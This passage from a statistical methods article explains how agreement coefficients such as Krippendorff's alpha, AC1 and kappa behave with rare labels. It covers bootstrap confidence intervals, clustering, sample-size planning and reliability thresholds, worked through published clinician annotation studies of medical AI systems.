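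This seems to make alpha the right choice for labels that people will use to find or count rare errors. The critics are still right that an alpha of 0.45 is easy to misread as evidence of poor clinicians, and that alpha varies with the material being judged. But a statistic that doesn't distinguish skill from guessing is a poor replacement. Merging labels to reduce the imbalance doesn't help much either, and it is impossible with only two labels.

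### How the choice of statistic changes published results

The choice can reverse a comparison. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that checks statements about a patient against the patient's medical record. To create a benchmark, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 hospital stays. A language model wrote some of the summaries, and the patients' own doctors wrote the others. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported by the record, not supported, or not addressed.

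Chung and colleagues used percent agreement as their main measure and added AC1 because label imbalance affects it relatively little. With three labels, the chance agreement used in AC1 is half the expected disagreement used in alpha, so nominal alpha can be calculated from the published percent agreement and AC1, apart from rounding error. The last column gives alpha values inferred this way.

| Statements | Agreement | AC1 | Implied alpha |
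|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries, single facts | 88.5% | 0.88 | at most 0.32 |
| Model's summaries, whole sentences | 84.7% | 0.83 | at most 0.41 |
| Doctors' summaries, single facts | 73.3% | 0.64 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Doctors' summaries, whole sentences | 66.6% | 0.52 | 0.43–0.47 |

The clinicians agreed much better about the model's summaries than about the doctors' when agreement was measured by AC1, but worse when it was measured by alpha. The model had written its summaries from the same notes the clinicians checked, so at least 90% of the labels for its single facts must have been "supported". The doctors had also drawn on conversations and on notes missing from the dataset, and many of their statements had no support in the record. The doctors' summaries therefore gave the clinicians more chances to show they could tell the labels apart.

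Chung and colleagues conclude that the model's single facts gave the most consistent set of reference labels. That is fair if "consistent" means that a second clinician would usually give the same label. It is much less clear that the clinicians agreed on which of the model's statements lacked support, and those are the statements a fact-checking system is meant to find.

Their results for the rarer labels are consistent with this worry. Among the model's single facts that at least one clinician called "not supported", agreement was 34.0% and AC1 was 0.09. Selecting statements this way removes most of the easy agreements, which makes the figures look worse than they are. When three clinicians split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives 33% agreement. So 34% agreement mostly means that the clinicians were split.

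Across all four groups of statements, at least one clinician chose "not supported" for 3,402 statements, and all three clinicians chose different labels for 478. With agreement between 31% and 34%, this implies that all three chose "not supported" for only about 4% to 8% of the 3,402. The definition may partly explain this disagreement, since "not supported" covered both contradictions and partial support.

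Imbalance doesn't always explain low coefficients as fully as researchers suggest. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of oncologists answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For simple questions that a single document could answer, Cohen's kappa was 0.69 at a Munich hospital but 0.34 in MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records. Moll and colleagues attribute the low value to prevalence, because 72.5% of the answers in MIMIC-IV were "False".

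The oncologists agreed on 75.0% of those 40 questions, so they disagreed on ten. With two evenly split labels, 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.50. A 72.5/27.5 split lowers this to about 0.37, near the reported 0.34. Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement therefore comes from ordinary disagreement. The comparison with Munich gives more support to the paper's explanation, because the mix of answers accounts for a little over half of the gap in kappa between the two hospitals' records. Agreement in Munich was 83.3%, and with the same level of chance agreement as Munich, MIMIC-IV would have had a kappa of about 0.54.

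The hardest questions in Munich show the opposite effect. The oncologists agreed on 61.4% of them, but kappa was 0.57. These questions asked them to combine several criteria, and their answers varied so much that random pairing would have matched only about 10%. This set therefore has lower percent agreement than the other (61.4% against 75.0%) but higher kappa (0.57 against 0.34).

A similar check applies outside medicine. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank three chatbot responses by how manipulative they were, and obtained an alpha of 0.23. They attribute this partly to skewed labels, since annotators ranked the response designed to be manipulative above the ordinary one in 77% of ratings. If that two-way comparison were the whole task, evenly split labels with the same disagreement would give an alpha of about 0.45. This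 estimate is rough because the real task involved three responses, but it suggests that skew was only part of the problem. Their other explanation, that subtle manipulation is ambiguous, probably matters at least as much.

Numerical scores have a similar problem when annotators use only a narrow part of the scale. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026), two annotators scored three language models' work on German news claims from 0 to 10. Averaged over six qualities, interval alpha was 0.157 and AC2 was 0.764. For the coherence of the models' justifications, alpha was −0.043, the lowest of the six, while AC2 was 0.822, the second highest.

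Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the narrow range of scores. The two annotators' coherence scores differed by only 0.46 points on average, and 92% of the pairs were within one point, so large disagreements about quality are unlikely. But the average difference between annotators is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the three models, which an automated judge put less than 0.2 points apart for coherence on the same scale.

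The analysis may also have lowered alpha. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues averaged each annotator's scores for the three models before comparing the annotators. If both annotators consistently preferred one model, averaging removed that agreement from the data, leaving only the differences between claims.

### Reporting each label separately

Publishing the counts is the simplest way to avoid most of these arguments. With two annotators and two labels, there are three counts: the units both gave the first label, the units both gave the second, and the splits, where they disagreed. For the 200 pairs with partial and full support merged, the counts are 34 "supported", 150 "none" and 16 splits. A reader can quickly calculate prevalence, alpha, AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa from them.

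Agreement on each label should accompany the counts. It is twice the number of units on which both annotators chose the label, divided by the total number of times they used it. In a companion paper to their account of the paradox, Cicchetti and Feinstein themselves recommended reporting separate figures for positive and negative labels. The calculation also works with three labels:

| Label | Times used | Times the other annotator agreed | Agreement on the label |
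|---|---|---|---|
| None | 316 | 300 | 95% |
| Partial | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| Full | 46 | 32 | 70% |
| Partial or full, merged | 84 | 68 | 81% |

These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they are hard to interpret without each label's prevalence. "None" makes up 79% of the labels, so random pairing would produce 79% agreement on it, which makes the observed 95% less impressive than it looks. Random pairing would produce only about 10% agreement on "partial", so the observed 42% is poor but well above chance.

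If the same two people labelled everything, the report should count the splits in each direction, since 16 splits that all go the same way suggest that one annotator is stricter. If the study compares models with different error rates, the report should give prevalence and agreement on each label separately for each model. If the rare label occurs only a few times, counts are more informative than percentages.

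For Kim and colleagues' factuality labels, the three counts would replace the range of values inferred above. An alpha of 0.512 corresponds to an AC1 of 0.95 if 5% of the labels are "non-factual" and 0.83 if 15% are. Either AC1, reported instead of alpha, would have made the labels look highly reliable, even though a second doctor would have rejected more than four in ten of the "non-factual" ones.

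## Putting a confidence interval around alpha

Another 200 pairs from the same study, labelled by the same two people, would give a slightly different alpha. A confidence interval shows how different it might be. If a team drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the alpha of the full material. The actual percentage is the method's coverage, which is far below 95% for some methods.

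A confidence interval for alpha is hard to calculate because alpha depends on a ratio whose numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample. Zapf and colleagues argue that the bootstrap is the only suitable method because alpha's distribution is unknown. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the original sample, which stands in for the full material.

There are also approximate formulas for large samples. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, give one for Scott's pi, which is practically the same as alpha in large samples. With two annotators, two labels and N independent units, the variance (the square of the standard error) is about:

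((1 − α) / N) × [(1 − α)(1 − 2α) + α(2 − α) / (2p(1 − p))]

Here p is again the rarer label's share of all labels. For the 200 pairs with partial and full support merged, alpha is 0.759 and p is 0.21, so the standard error is 0.057. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from about 0.65 to 0.87. The formula is useful for planning a study and checking published intervals, but the bootstrap also works with more labels, more annotators and missing data.

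### The standard bootstrap

1. Put all the labels for each unit in one row.
2. Draw as many rows as there are units, at random and with replacement. Some rows will come up several times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Compute observed disagreement, expected disagreement and alpha from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting alphas. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

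One resample of the 200 merged pairs (34 agreed "supported", 150 agreed "none" and 16 splits) might contain 30, 152 and 18 respectively, which gives an alpha of 0.714. Another might contain 38, 149 and 13, which gives 0.813.

Resampling has to keep each row whole, because alpha measures agreement between the labels within a row. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), which measures how consistently a language model labels the same texts, instead resamples single annotation records, each containing one label from one run. This would work badly for two clinicians, because both labels of a given unit would appear in only about 40% of resamples. A label drawn twice could also be paired with its own copy, which would count as agreement.

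More resamples make the limits vary less between runs. For the merged pairs, repeating the whole procedure would typically move the lower limit by about 0.005 with 1,000 resamples and 0.0015 with 10,000. But even a million resamples of 200 pairs add no information beyond those pairs, and they can't correct for an unrepresentative subset. The interval also treats the annotators as fixed, so if the same two clinicians labelled everything, it shows how alpha might vary with other statements but not with other clinicians.

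### Krippendorff's own algorithm

*Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) describes a different procedure, which Hayes's KALPHA macros use. The procedure lists every pair of labels within each unit and draws from this list instead of drawing whole units. It recomputes only observed disagreement and keeps expected disagreement at its original value, which Krippendorff considers generally more stable.

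An algorithm that draws pairs separately gives intervals that are too narrow when units have more than two labels, because pairs from the same unit aren't independent. With five annotators, each unit has ten pairs, so 100 units have 1,000. If one annotator misreads a statement and the other four don't, four of that statement's ten pairs disagree because of a single mistake.

In simulations by Zapf and colleagues with 100 units, Krippendorff's algorithm had a median coverage of only 60%. They therefore used the standard bootstrap in their main study, which covered all 81 combinations of three sample sizes (50, 100 and 200 units), three numbers of raters (3, 5 and 10), three numbers of categories and three levels of agreement. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from each dataset. Coverage was close to 95%, especially with 200 units. In the three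 scenarios where they deleted half the labels at random, coverage was still between 93.6% and 94.8%.

All of these scenarios had at least three raters, so the 60% probably doesn't apply to studies with two labels per unit. Two labels form only one pair, so drawing pairs is much like drawing units. The remaining difference is that the expected disagreement is held fixed. With two annotators and two possible labels, the large-sample formulas imply that this makes the interval slightly too wide, if anything. A resample with more "supported" labels than usual tends to have more splits but also a higher expected disagreement, and the two partly cancel in the ratio. Fixing the expected disagreement prevents this cancellation. For the merged pairs, it raises the standard error only from 0.057 to 0.058.

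Krippendorff revised the algorithm in October 2016, two months after Zapf and colleagues' paper came out. Krippendorff (2016), in *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation*, a message to users of the R programming language, explains that one of Hayes's students had found odd results for very sparse data. The revised algorithm still draws pairs and keeps expected disagreement fixed. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper about an R package of that name, cites the revised version and reports that its intervals are far too narrow, with 74% coverage in one example.

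The choice of software therefore matters. Marzi and colleagues' K-Alpha Calculator draws whole rows and recomputes alpha each time. The R package icr can run both procedures. It lists the results of Krippendorff's algorithm as "bootstraps" and those of the standard one as "bootstrapsNP", according to its manual page on R-universe. A study with three or more annotators should report which procedure it used.

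Some programs also print a standard error for Fleiss' kappa that is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero, so it shouldn't be used in a confidence interval. With two annotators and two labels, it is 1/√N, no matter how rare one of the labels is. For Kim and colleagues' 972 factuality statements, that would give ±0.06, less than half the margin they report.

### Small samples and rare labels

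The standard bootstrap also fails when there are very few units. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, simulated numerical scores for 16 units with 4 annotators, 8 units with 8, and 4 units with 16. Intervals that kept expected disagreement fixed had very poor coverage, although Hughes had recommended a version of that method a year earlier. Recomputing expected disagreement for each resample helped, but coverage was still much too low. With so few units, a resample contains many duplicates and varies less than a fresh sample would.

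Hughes recommends the jackknife for small samples. It leaves out one unit at a time and calculates the standard error from the resulting changes in the estimate. In these simulations, its intervals contained the true alpha close to 95% of the time. Hughes couldn't measure this coverage for nominal labels because those simulations had no exactly defined true alpha. *Package 'krippendorffsalpha'*, a manual on R-universe, gives the same advice for smaller samples and describes the bootstrap as safe for larger ones.

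On the 12-unit test data, Hughes's earlier bootstrap gave an interval from 0.459 to 1.000, while the jackknife gave 0.228 to 0.951, so the choice of method can matter a lot. The bootstrap's upper limit is exactly 1 because only three of the 12 units contain any disagreement. About 3% of resamples miss all three and have an alpha of 1, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the top.

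Rare labels cause the same problem in samples that look large enough. Suppose two clinicians label 100 statements. Both call 96 factual and two non-factual, and they split on the other two. Alpha is 0.658, but:

- in about 12% of resamples, neither split comes up but at least one agreed error does, and alpha is 1;
- in another 12%, at least one split comes up but neither agreed error does, and alpha is 0 or slightly below;
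- in nearly 2%, none of the four statements comes up, so all the labels are the same and alpha is undefined.

If the analyst drops the undefined resamples, the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 1.00. This is very wide, as it should be with only four statements. The interval for the surgical chatbot answers was equally uninformative, for much the same reason.

Some programs may count an undefined resample as 0 or 1 instead of dropping it, so a study should report how many resamples were undefined and how it treated them.

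The bootstrap can also produce an interval that is far too narrow. If two annotators agree on all 30 units, every resample shows perfect agreement, although zero disagreements in 30 units are compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 10%. If the annotators use the rare label only once between them, alpha is 0 and the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0, as if we could be nearly certain that they did no better than chance. Krippendorff lists both cases among those where bootstrapping doesn't apply.

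With less extreme data, the main sign of a rare label is a lopsided interval. All four of Kim and colleagues' intervals extend further below alpha than above it. For factuality, the limits are 0.140 below the estimate and 0.124 above it. The percentile method allows for this asymmetry, while adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors doesn't.

### Statements that belong together

Both the formula and the standard bootstrap assume that units are independent, but statements that answer the same query usually aren't. Suppose all four responses to a question about a sore throat recommend the same doubtful home remedy. Two clinicians who disagree about the remedy will probably disagree four times, but we learn little more from this than from a single disagreement. The statements also share two annotators, so an unusually strict annotator will affect the whole group.

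Such a group is a cluster. Clustering doesn't change alpha, but it does make alpha less certain. The usual correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of units per cluster, and ρ measures how much more alike two units from the same cluster are than two from different clusters. For alpha, it mostly matters whether disagreements occur together. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the interval should be wider by a factor of the design effect's square root. In Kim and colleagues' study, a response had about 20 statements, and a query had about 80 across its four responses.

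| ρ | 4 units per cluster | 20 units (one response) | 80 units (one query) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 2.22 |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 2.98 |

The table shows how many times wider the interval should be than one that ignores clustering. Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. If ρ is 0.05 and a team relabels whole queries, the correct interval is more than twice as wide.

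Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, simulated kappa for clusters of two to four items. Standard errors grew with the similarity within clusters, roughly in line with the design effect. An analysis that ignored the clusters did not account for this increase and produced far too many false positives when similarity was above 0.3.

The bootstrap is easy to adapt. The analyst draws whole queries with replacement, keeps every double-labelled statement from each drawn query, and computes alpha from the pooled statements. A query that is drawn twice contributes all its statements twice. Resamples may differ in size because some queries have more statements than others, but this isn't a problem.

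Recent evaluations of AI systems have used this method to calculate confidence intervals for kappa. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* resampled patients, keeping each patient's nine findings together. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* resampled whole conversations because each contained several rated tasks.

Precision then depends mostly on the number of clusters. In most of Vanbelle's simulations, 20 clusters were enough for reasonable error rates. With only eight or twelve queries, even the clustered bootstrap probably gives intervals that are too narrow, for the same reason that the ordinary bootstrap does with eight or twelve units. A jackknife that leaves out one query at a time seems a better choice. If the same pair of clinicians labelled several queries, those queries aren't fully independent either,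 and a cautious analyst would treat everything the pair labelled as one cluster.

### Checking the intervals in Kim and colleagues' study

Kim and colleagues computed the intervals for alpha from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, but they don't say whether they drew single judgements, responses or queries. They drew whole cases for most other intervals in the paper. The formula for independent units gives a rough check on the intervals for alpha. The reported margin in the table is half the width of the published interval.

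| Task | Reported margin | Margin if units are independent | Assumed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieval | ±0.107 | ±0.108 | 1,280 pairs, 3% supported |
| Evidence selection | ±0.019 | ±0.036 | 416 pairs, half of them matches |
| Factuality | ±0.132 | ±0.090 | 972 statements, 10% non-factual |
| Completeness | ±0.073 | ±0.073 | 328 pairs, half supported |

The ±0.036 margin for evidence selection holds only for the most favourable mix of labels, and the real mix was much less favourable. About 1,270 of the 1,627 references matched a retrieved passage, so only around 5% or 6% of the 26,032 pairs were matches. At 6%, the margin for 416 pairs would be about ±0.08.

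The numbers fit much better if 416 is the number of references, as suggested earlier, which would make 6,656 pairs. If 6% of the pairs were matches and the bootstrap drew pairs one by one, the margin would be ±0.019, exactly as reported. But the interval would then ignore that the 16 pairs for a reference are not independent, since an annotator who links a reference to the wrong passage can create two disagreements at once.

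The factuality interval may be wider than expected because the statements were clustered or because non-factual labels were rarer than 10%. If the team relabelled whole queries, the 972 statements came from only about 12 queries, and a bootstrap that resampled queries would give the reported margin with a ρ of only about 0.015. For independent statements, the margin is ±0.124 if 5% of labels are non-factual and ±0.132 if a little over 4% are.

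If the bootstrap drew whole queries, the interval from 0.372 to 0.636 already allows for clustering, though it rests on few clusters. If the bootstrap drew single statements, the interval doesn't account for clustering, and the real uncertainty may be greater. For example, if the team relabelled whole queries and ρ was 0.02, the interval should run from about 0.30 to 0.72.

The intervals for the other tasks suggest that the bootstrap resampled single judgements. The completeness interval is almost exactly what 328 independent pairs would give, whether half or 60% of them were supported. Resampling whole queries would probably have given a wider interval. The retrieval interval is less informative because its expected width depends on how many pairs were supported. The passages covered about 41% of must-have statements, which requires at least 2.5% of pairs to be supported, so 3% is plausible.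 If 5% were supported, the margin for independent pairs would be ±0.084, and the reported interval would be wide enough to allow for some clustering.

All this is inferred from published summaries. If the released annotations include the second labels, anyone can settle the question by counting the queries and the non-factual labels, then running both versions of the bootstrap. Until then, it seems safest to treat the width of the factuality interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

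### How many units a given precision needs

A team can rearrange the formula to calculate how many units it needs to label twice. It has to guess alpha and the prevalence of the rarer label, ideally from a pilot. The table gives the approximate number of independent units needed.

| Rarer label | ±0.10, alpha 0.5 | ±0.10, alpha 0.8 | ±0.05, alpha 0.5 | ±0.05, alpha 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 290 | 140 | 1,150 | 550 |
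| 20% | 450 | 220 | 1,800 | 890 |
| 10% | 800 | 400 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 1,520 | 770 | 6,070 | 3,070 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many units. For an alpha near 0.5 and a margin of ±0.10, the team needs about 150 to 160 uses of the rarer label, whether its prevalence is 5% or 10%. The team can therefore plan without knowing the prevalence exactly, by drawing random statements until the two annotators have used "non-factual" about 150 times between them.

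Clustering increases these numbers by the design effect. Suppose a team expects an alpha of 0.5 and 10% non-factual labels, wants a margin of ±0.10, and assumes that ρ is 0.02:

- If it relabels whole queries with 80 statements each, it needs about 2,060 statements from 26 queries.
- If it relabels one whole response per query, it needs about 1,100 statements from 55 queries.
- If it picks five statements per query, it needs about 860 statements from 170 queries.

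The last option needs the fewest labels but the most reading, since the clinician has to read 170 questions and expert answers. One response per query looks like a reasonable compromise. It also avoids counting the same doubtful claim four times when it appears in all four responses.

A very narrow interval may not be worth the extra labelling. To reduce the factuality margin from ±0.132 to ±0.05 with the same kind of sample, Kim and colleagues would have had to label about 6,800 statements twice, more than 40% of the total. Developing clearer guidelines for "unverifiable" statements would probably have been a better use of the clinicians' time.

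## Judging whether the agreement is high enough

Researchers usually judge a coefficient like 0.512 against one of two scales. Medical papers mostly use the scale in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, which has six bands: poor (below 0), slight (0 to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). Content analysts follow a stricter rule from Krippendorff. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data with a lower alpha.

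| Task in Kim and colleagues' study | Alpha | 95% interval | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence selection | 0.926 | 0.906–0.944 | almost perfect | reliable |
| Evidence retrieval | 0.757 | 0.638–0.852 | substantial | tentative |
| Completeness | 0.742 | 0.666–0.812 | substantial | tentative |
| Factuality | 0.512 | 0.372–0.636 | moderate | discard |

Kim and colleagues describe their agreement on factuality as moderate, which is correct on the first scale, but the labels are unacceptable on the second. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, because the whole interval lies below 0.667. If the interval ignores clustering, a more realistic one might run from about 0.30 to 0.72, which would include 0.667 but not 0.800. The intervals for retrieval and completeness extend below 0.667 and above 0.800, so those labels could belong in any of Krippendorff's three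 groups.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend reporting the probability that the true alpha is below the chosen minimum. In their example, five observers judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, and ordinal alpha was 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate a 1% chance that the true value is below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it is below 0.80. The 1% is probably too low, because their bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when units have more than two labels. Nominal alpha for the same articles was 0.48, so whether these data pass depends on the version of alpha used. For Kim and colleagues' factuality labels, the published interval implies a roughly 99% chance that the true alpha is below 0.667.

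### Where the thresholds come from

Landis and Koch divided the values into named ranges so that they could describe a single worked example consistently, and they called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". In the example, two neurologists classified patients' records as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients from New Orleans.

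The label depends on the coefficient even for the data that Landis and Koch analysed. Calculated from the published counts for the Winnipeg patients, Cohen's kappa is 0.21 ("fair") but alpha is 0.18 ("slight"). Alpha is lower because the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of these patients and the New Orleans neurologist in only 44.

The threshold of 0.8 has a slightly firmer basis. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, where he remarked that in content analysis, correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended not to be statistically significant when the reliability of the labels was below 0.8. Unreliable labels have this effect only in that kind of analysis, and only if the disagreements are random. Krippendorff proposed the lower limit of 0.67 very cautiously, and by 2004 he considered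 even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

Neither scale reflects the consequences of a wrong medical label. Krippendorff advises setting the minimum alpha according to how serious the consequences of a mistaken conclusion would be, with a higher minimum for more serious consequences. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* reproduces sample sizes from Krippendorff's 2019 textbook for three minimums (0.667, 0.800 and 0.900), which implies that the analyst is meant to choose.

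One way to judge whether alpha is high enough is to convert it into the chance that a second clinician would confirm a label. As shown earlier, that chance is p + alpha × (1 − p) for a label with prevalence p.

| Alpha | Confirmed, if 10% of labels are "non-factual" | Confirmed, if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.512 | 56% | 76% |
| 0.667 | 70% | 83% |
| 0.800 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.900 | 91% | 95% |

Suppose a hospital deletes sentences from its patient leaflets whenever one clinician calls them non-factual, and wants a second clinician to agree at least nine times in ten. It needs an alpha of about 0.89 if 10% of labels are "non-factual", or 0.80 if half are. Another hospital might use the label only to choose sentences for a specialist to check, and accept that half of them will be fine. If 10% of its labels are "non-factual", it could accept an alpha of 0.44, as long as missed errors do little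 harm.

Low reliability can do much more harm with some patterns of disagreement than with others. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with five possible labels, added labelling errors, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the errors were random, they had largely no effect on what the network learned, even at a very low kappa. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high because the test labels had the same bias. This happened at kappas below about 0.55 when the input predicted the true label very strongly, but could happen even above 0.8 when the input predicted it weakly.

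This matters for Kim and colleagues because they trained their evidence filter on the retrieval labels. We can't tell from an alpha of 0.757 whether the filter learned to recognise relevant passages or partly learned the annotators' habits.

In *Iota Reliability Concept of the Second Generation*, Berding and Pargmann (2022) tried to base cut-offs on the consequences of unreliable labels. They simulated about six million rounds of labelling and recorded how much unreliable labels distorted the association between two variables, and how often a significance test then gave the wrong answer. This seems a much better basis for a threshold than convention. But their cut-offs are for studies that look for associations, so a study that counts false medical statements would need its own simulation.

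### Comparing 0.512 with other clinician studies

If no general threshold applies, it is tempting to ask whether 0.512 is normal for this kind of work. Three other studies asked medical experts to do something similar:

| Study | What the experts judged | Possible labels | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a statement is factual | 2 | Nominal alpha | 0.512 |
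| Bologna and colleagues | Whether a whole answer is correct | 3 | Randolph's kappa | 0.74 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Whether one sentence is correct | 3 | Randolph's kappa | 0.90 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Whether trials support a claim | 6 | Kappa | 0.124 |
| Aali and colleagues | How risky the errors in a text are | 4 | Alpha | 0.848 |
| Aali and colleagues | Whether a text is safe or unsafe | 2 | Alpha | 0.754 |

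*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 answers to 100 patients' questions. The questions came from the collection Kim and colleagues used for their patients' queries. GPT-4, a large Llama model and human doctors each answered every question, and three of six physicians rated each answer. The physicians agreed more when rating single sentences than when rating whole answers.

The values of 0.74 and 0.90 are not directly comparable with 0.512, because Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels, however often annotators use each one. With two labels, it equals the prevalence-adjusted kappa described earlier. Bologna and colleagues prefer Randolph's kappa because they think it captures agreement among experts better than alpha does. Hayes and Krippendorff object to an older statistic with the same chance correction because rarely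 used labels inflate it.

There is no good evidence here that one group of doctors agreed better than the other. Kim and colleagues' doctors probably agreed on 88% to 95% of statements, which would give a Randolph's kappa between 0.75 and 0.91, roughly comparable with the other study's values and almost exactly the same range. A kappa of 0.90 with three labels means about 93% agreement. At that level of agreement, alpha would be about 0.63 if 10% of the sentence ratings were in a single category other than "correct", and about 0.30 if only 5% were.

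At the other extreme, *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had five clinical experts check health claims from Reddit against abstracts of randomised trials. In the final round, each expert judged the same five claims. They chose "no relevant abstracts", meaning that the trials couldn't settle the claim, in 20 of the 25 judgements. All five experts chose it for three of the claims, yet kappa was only 0.124.

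If this is Fleiss' kappa, the published figures imply that pairs of experts agreed about 70% of the time, compared with 66% by chance. Much of the low value therefore comes from one label being so common, and five claims are far too few to estimate kappa precisely. When the experts judged the claims from their own clinical knowledge instead, kappa was −0.184. Joseph and colleagues considered about 0.5 a reasonable target for their task because it had so many labels. Kim and colleagues' 0.512 would meet that target, but their annotators had only two labels.

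*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest alpha. Twelve physicians graded the risk from errors in 840 texts written by language models, such as radiology summaries and translated hospital notes. More than one physician graded 90 of the texts, 15 from each of six tasks. Alpha ranged from 0.560 for shortened patient questions to 0.943 for translations into Spanish, but with only 15 texts per task, chance could have shifted these values a lot.

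Aali and colleagues asked the models to produce equal numbers of errors at four levels of severity, so no label was rare, which raises alpha a great deal. Their results imply that physicians judged a little over half of the 840 texts unsafe. If only 10% of the texts had been unsafe, and the physicians had made independent mistakes at the same rate, their alpha for safe against unsafe would have fallen from 0.754 to a little over 0.5, about the same as Kim and colleagues' value for factuality.

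This means we can't rank these studies by their coefficients, though it doesn't make 0.512 a good result. We also couldn't rank the sets of summaries in VeriFact by agreement alone. A fair comparison requires the same coefficient and a similar mix of labels, or the counts needed to calculate both.

### Vague rules and bundled labels

Asking why annotators disagree is more useful than asking whether they agree enough, because different causes need quite different remedies. The coefficient doesn't show the cause. Krippendorff (2008) points out that most reliability measures don't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. A team can learn more by taking 40 or 50 statements on which two annotators disagreed and asking each of them, separately, to write down a reason. Bologna and colleagues did something like this in two pilot studies, where physicians had to explain any ratings that differed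 widely from the others.

If a definition is vague, annotators tend to form their own versions of it and apply them consistently, so some use a label much more often than others. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned about 22 queries to each of their nine doctors, so the doctors' shares of "non-factual" labels should be broadly similar. A doctor with three times the average share is probably interpreting the definition differently. Comparing these shares uses all 15,970 original labels, so it can reveal a strict annotator who would not stand out in the 972 double-labelled statements.

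With a fixed pair of annotators, the direction of their disagreements is enough to show whether one is stricter. If 14 of 16 disagreements go the same way, two equally strict annotators would produce such an uneven result less than 1% of the time. With a larger team, the analyst can leave out one annotator at a time and recompute alpha. If alpha rises sharply when one annotator is left out, that annotator is the outlier.

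The remedy is a clearer written rule, with examples of borderline cases. The rule for "unverifiable" might specify which sources to search and for how long. It has to be in writing because annotators who settle doubtful cases among themselves will agree more without making the labels easier for others to reproduce. Krippendorff warns that agreement obtained this way is deceptively high. Once the rule is written, the team has to measure alpha again on new statements and relabel the old ones under the new rule.

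Sometimes the rule is clear enough but covers too much. Kim and colleagues' "non-factual" label combines contradicted, implausible and unverifiable statements, and contradictions are probably the easiest of these to agree on. To see how much this could matter, take the counts inferred earlier for a prevalence of 10%, and suppose that the doctors had also recorded their reasons. The division by reason is invented:

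| Question | Both say yes | Split | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it non-factual for any reason? | 55 | 85 | 0.52 |
| Is it contradicted? | 40 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Is it implausible or unverifiable? | 15 | 60 | 0.30 |

In this example, the doctors agree fairly well about which statements are wrong but poorly about which ones they can't confirm, so the overall alpha describes neither judgement well. A team that suspects this kind of difference should give each fault its own label and merge the labels later if the outcome measure requires it. Separate labels also make the results more useful, since a false statement about a dose is usually worse than a true one that is hard to look up.

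### Units that are too large or lack context

If two annotators give reasons that refer to different parts of the same text, the unit they are judging is too large. One physician may mark an answer down for a wrong dose that another overlooked or considered minor. This probably explains some of the improvement in agreement that Bologna and colleagues found when physicians judged sentences instead of whole answers. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because errors are rarer in sentences than in whole answers, and rare labels raise Randolph's kappa. But kappa was still 0.88 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any of its sentences was.

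Smaller units take longer to rate. The physicians needed an average of 460 seconds to rate six sentences from an answer, compared with 239 seconds for the whole answer. Rating only three sentences took about half the time of rating all six, and the scores correlated strongly.

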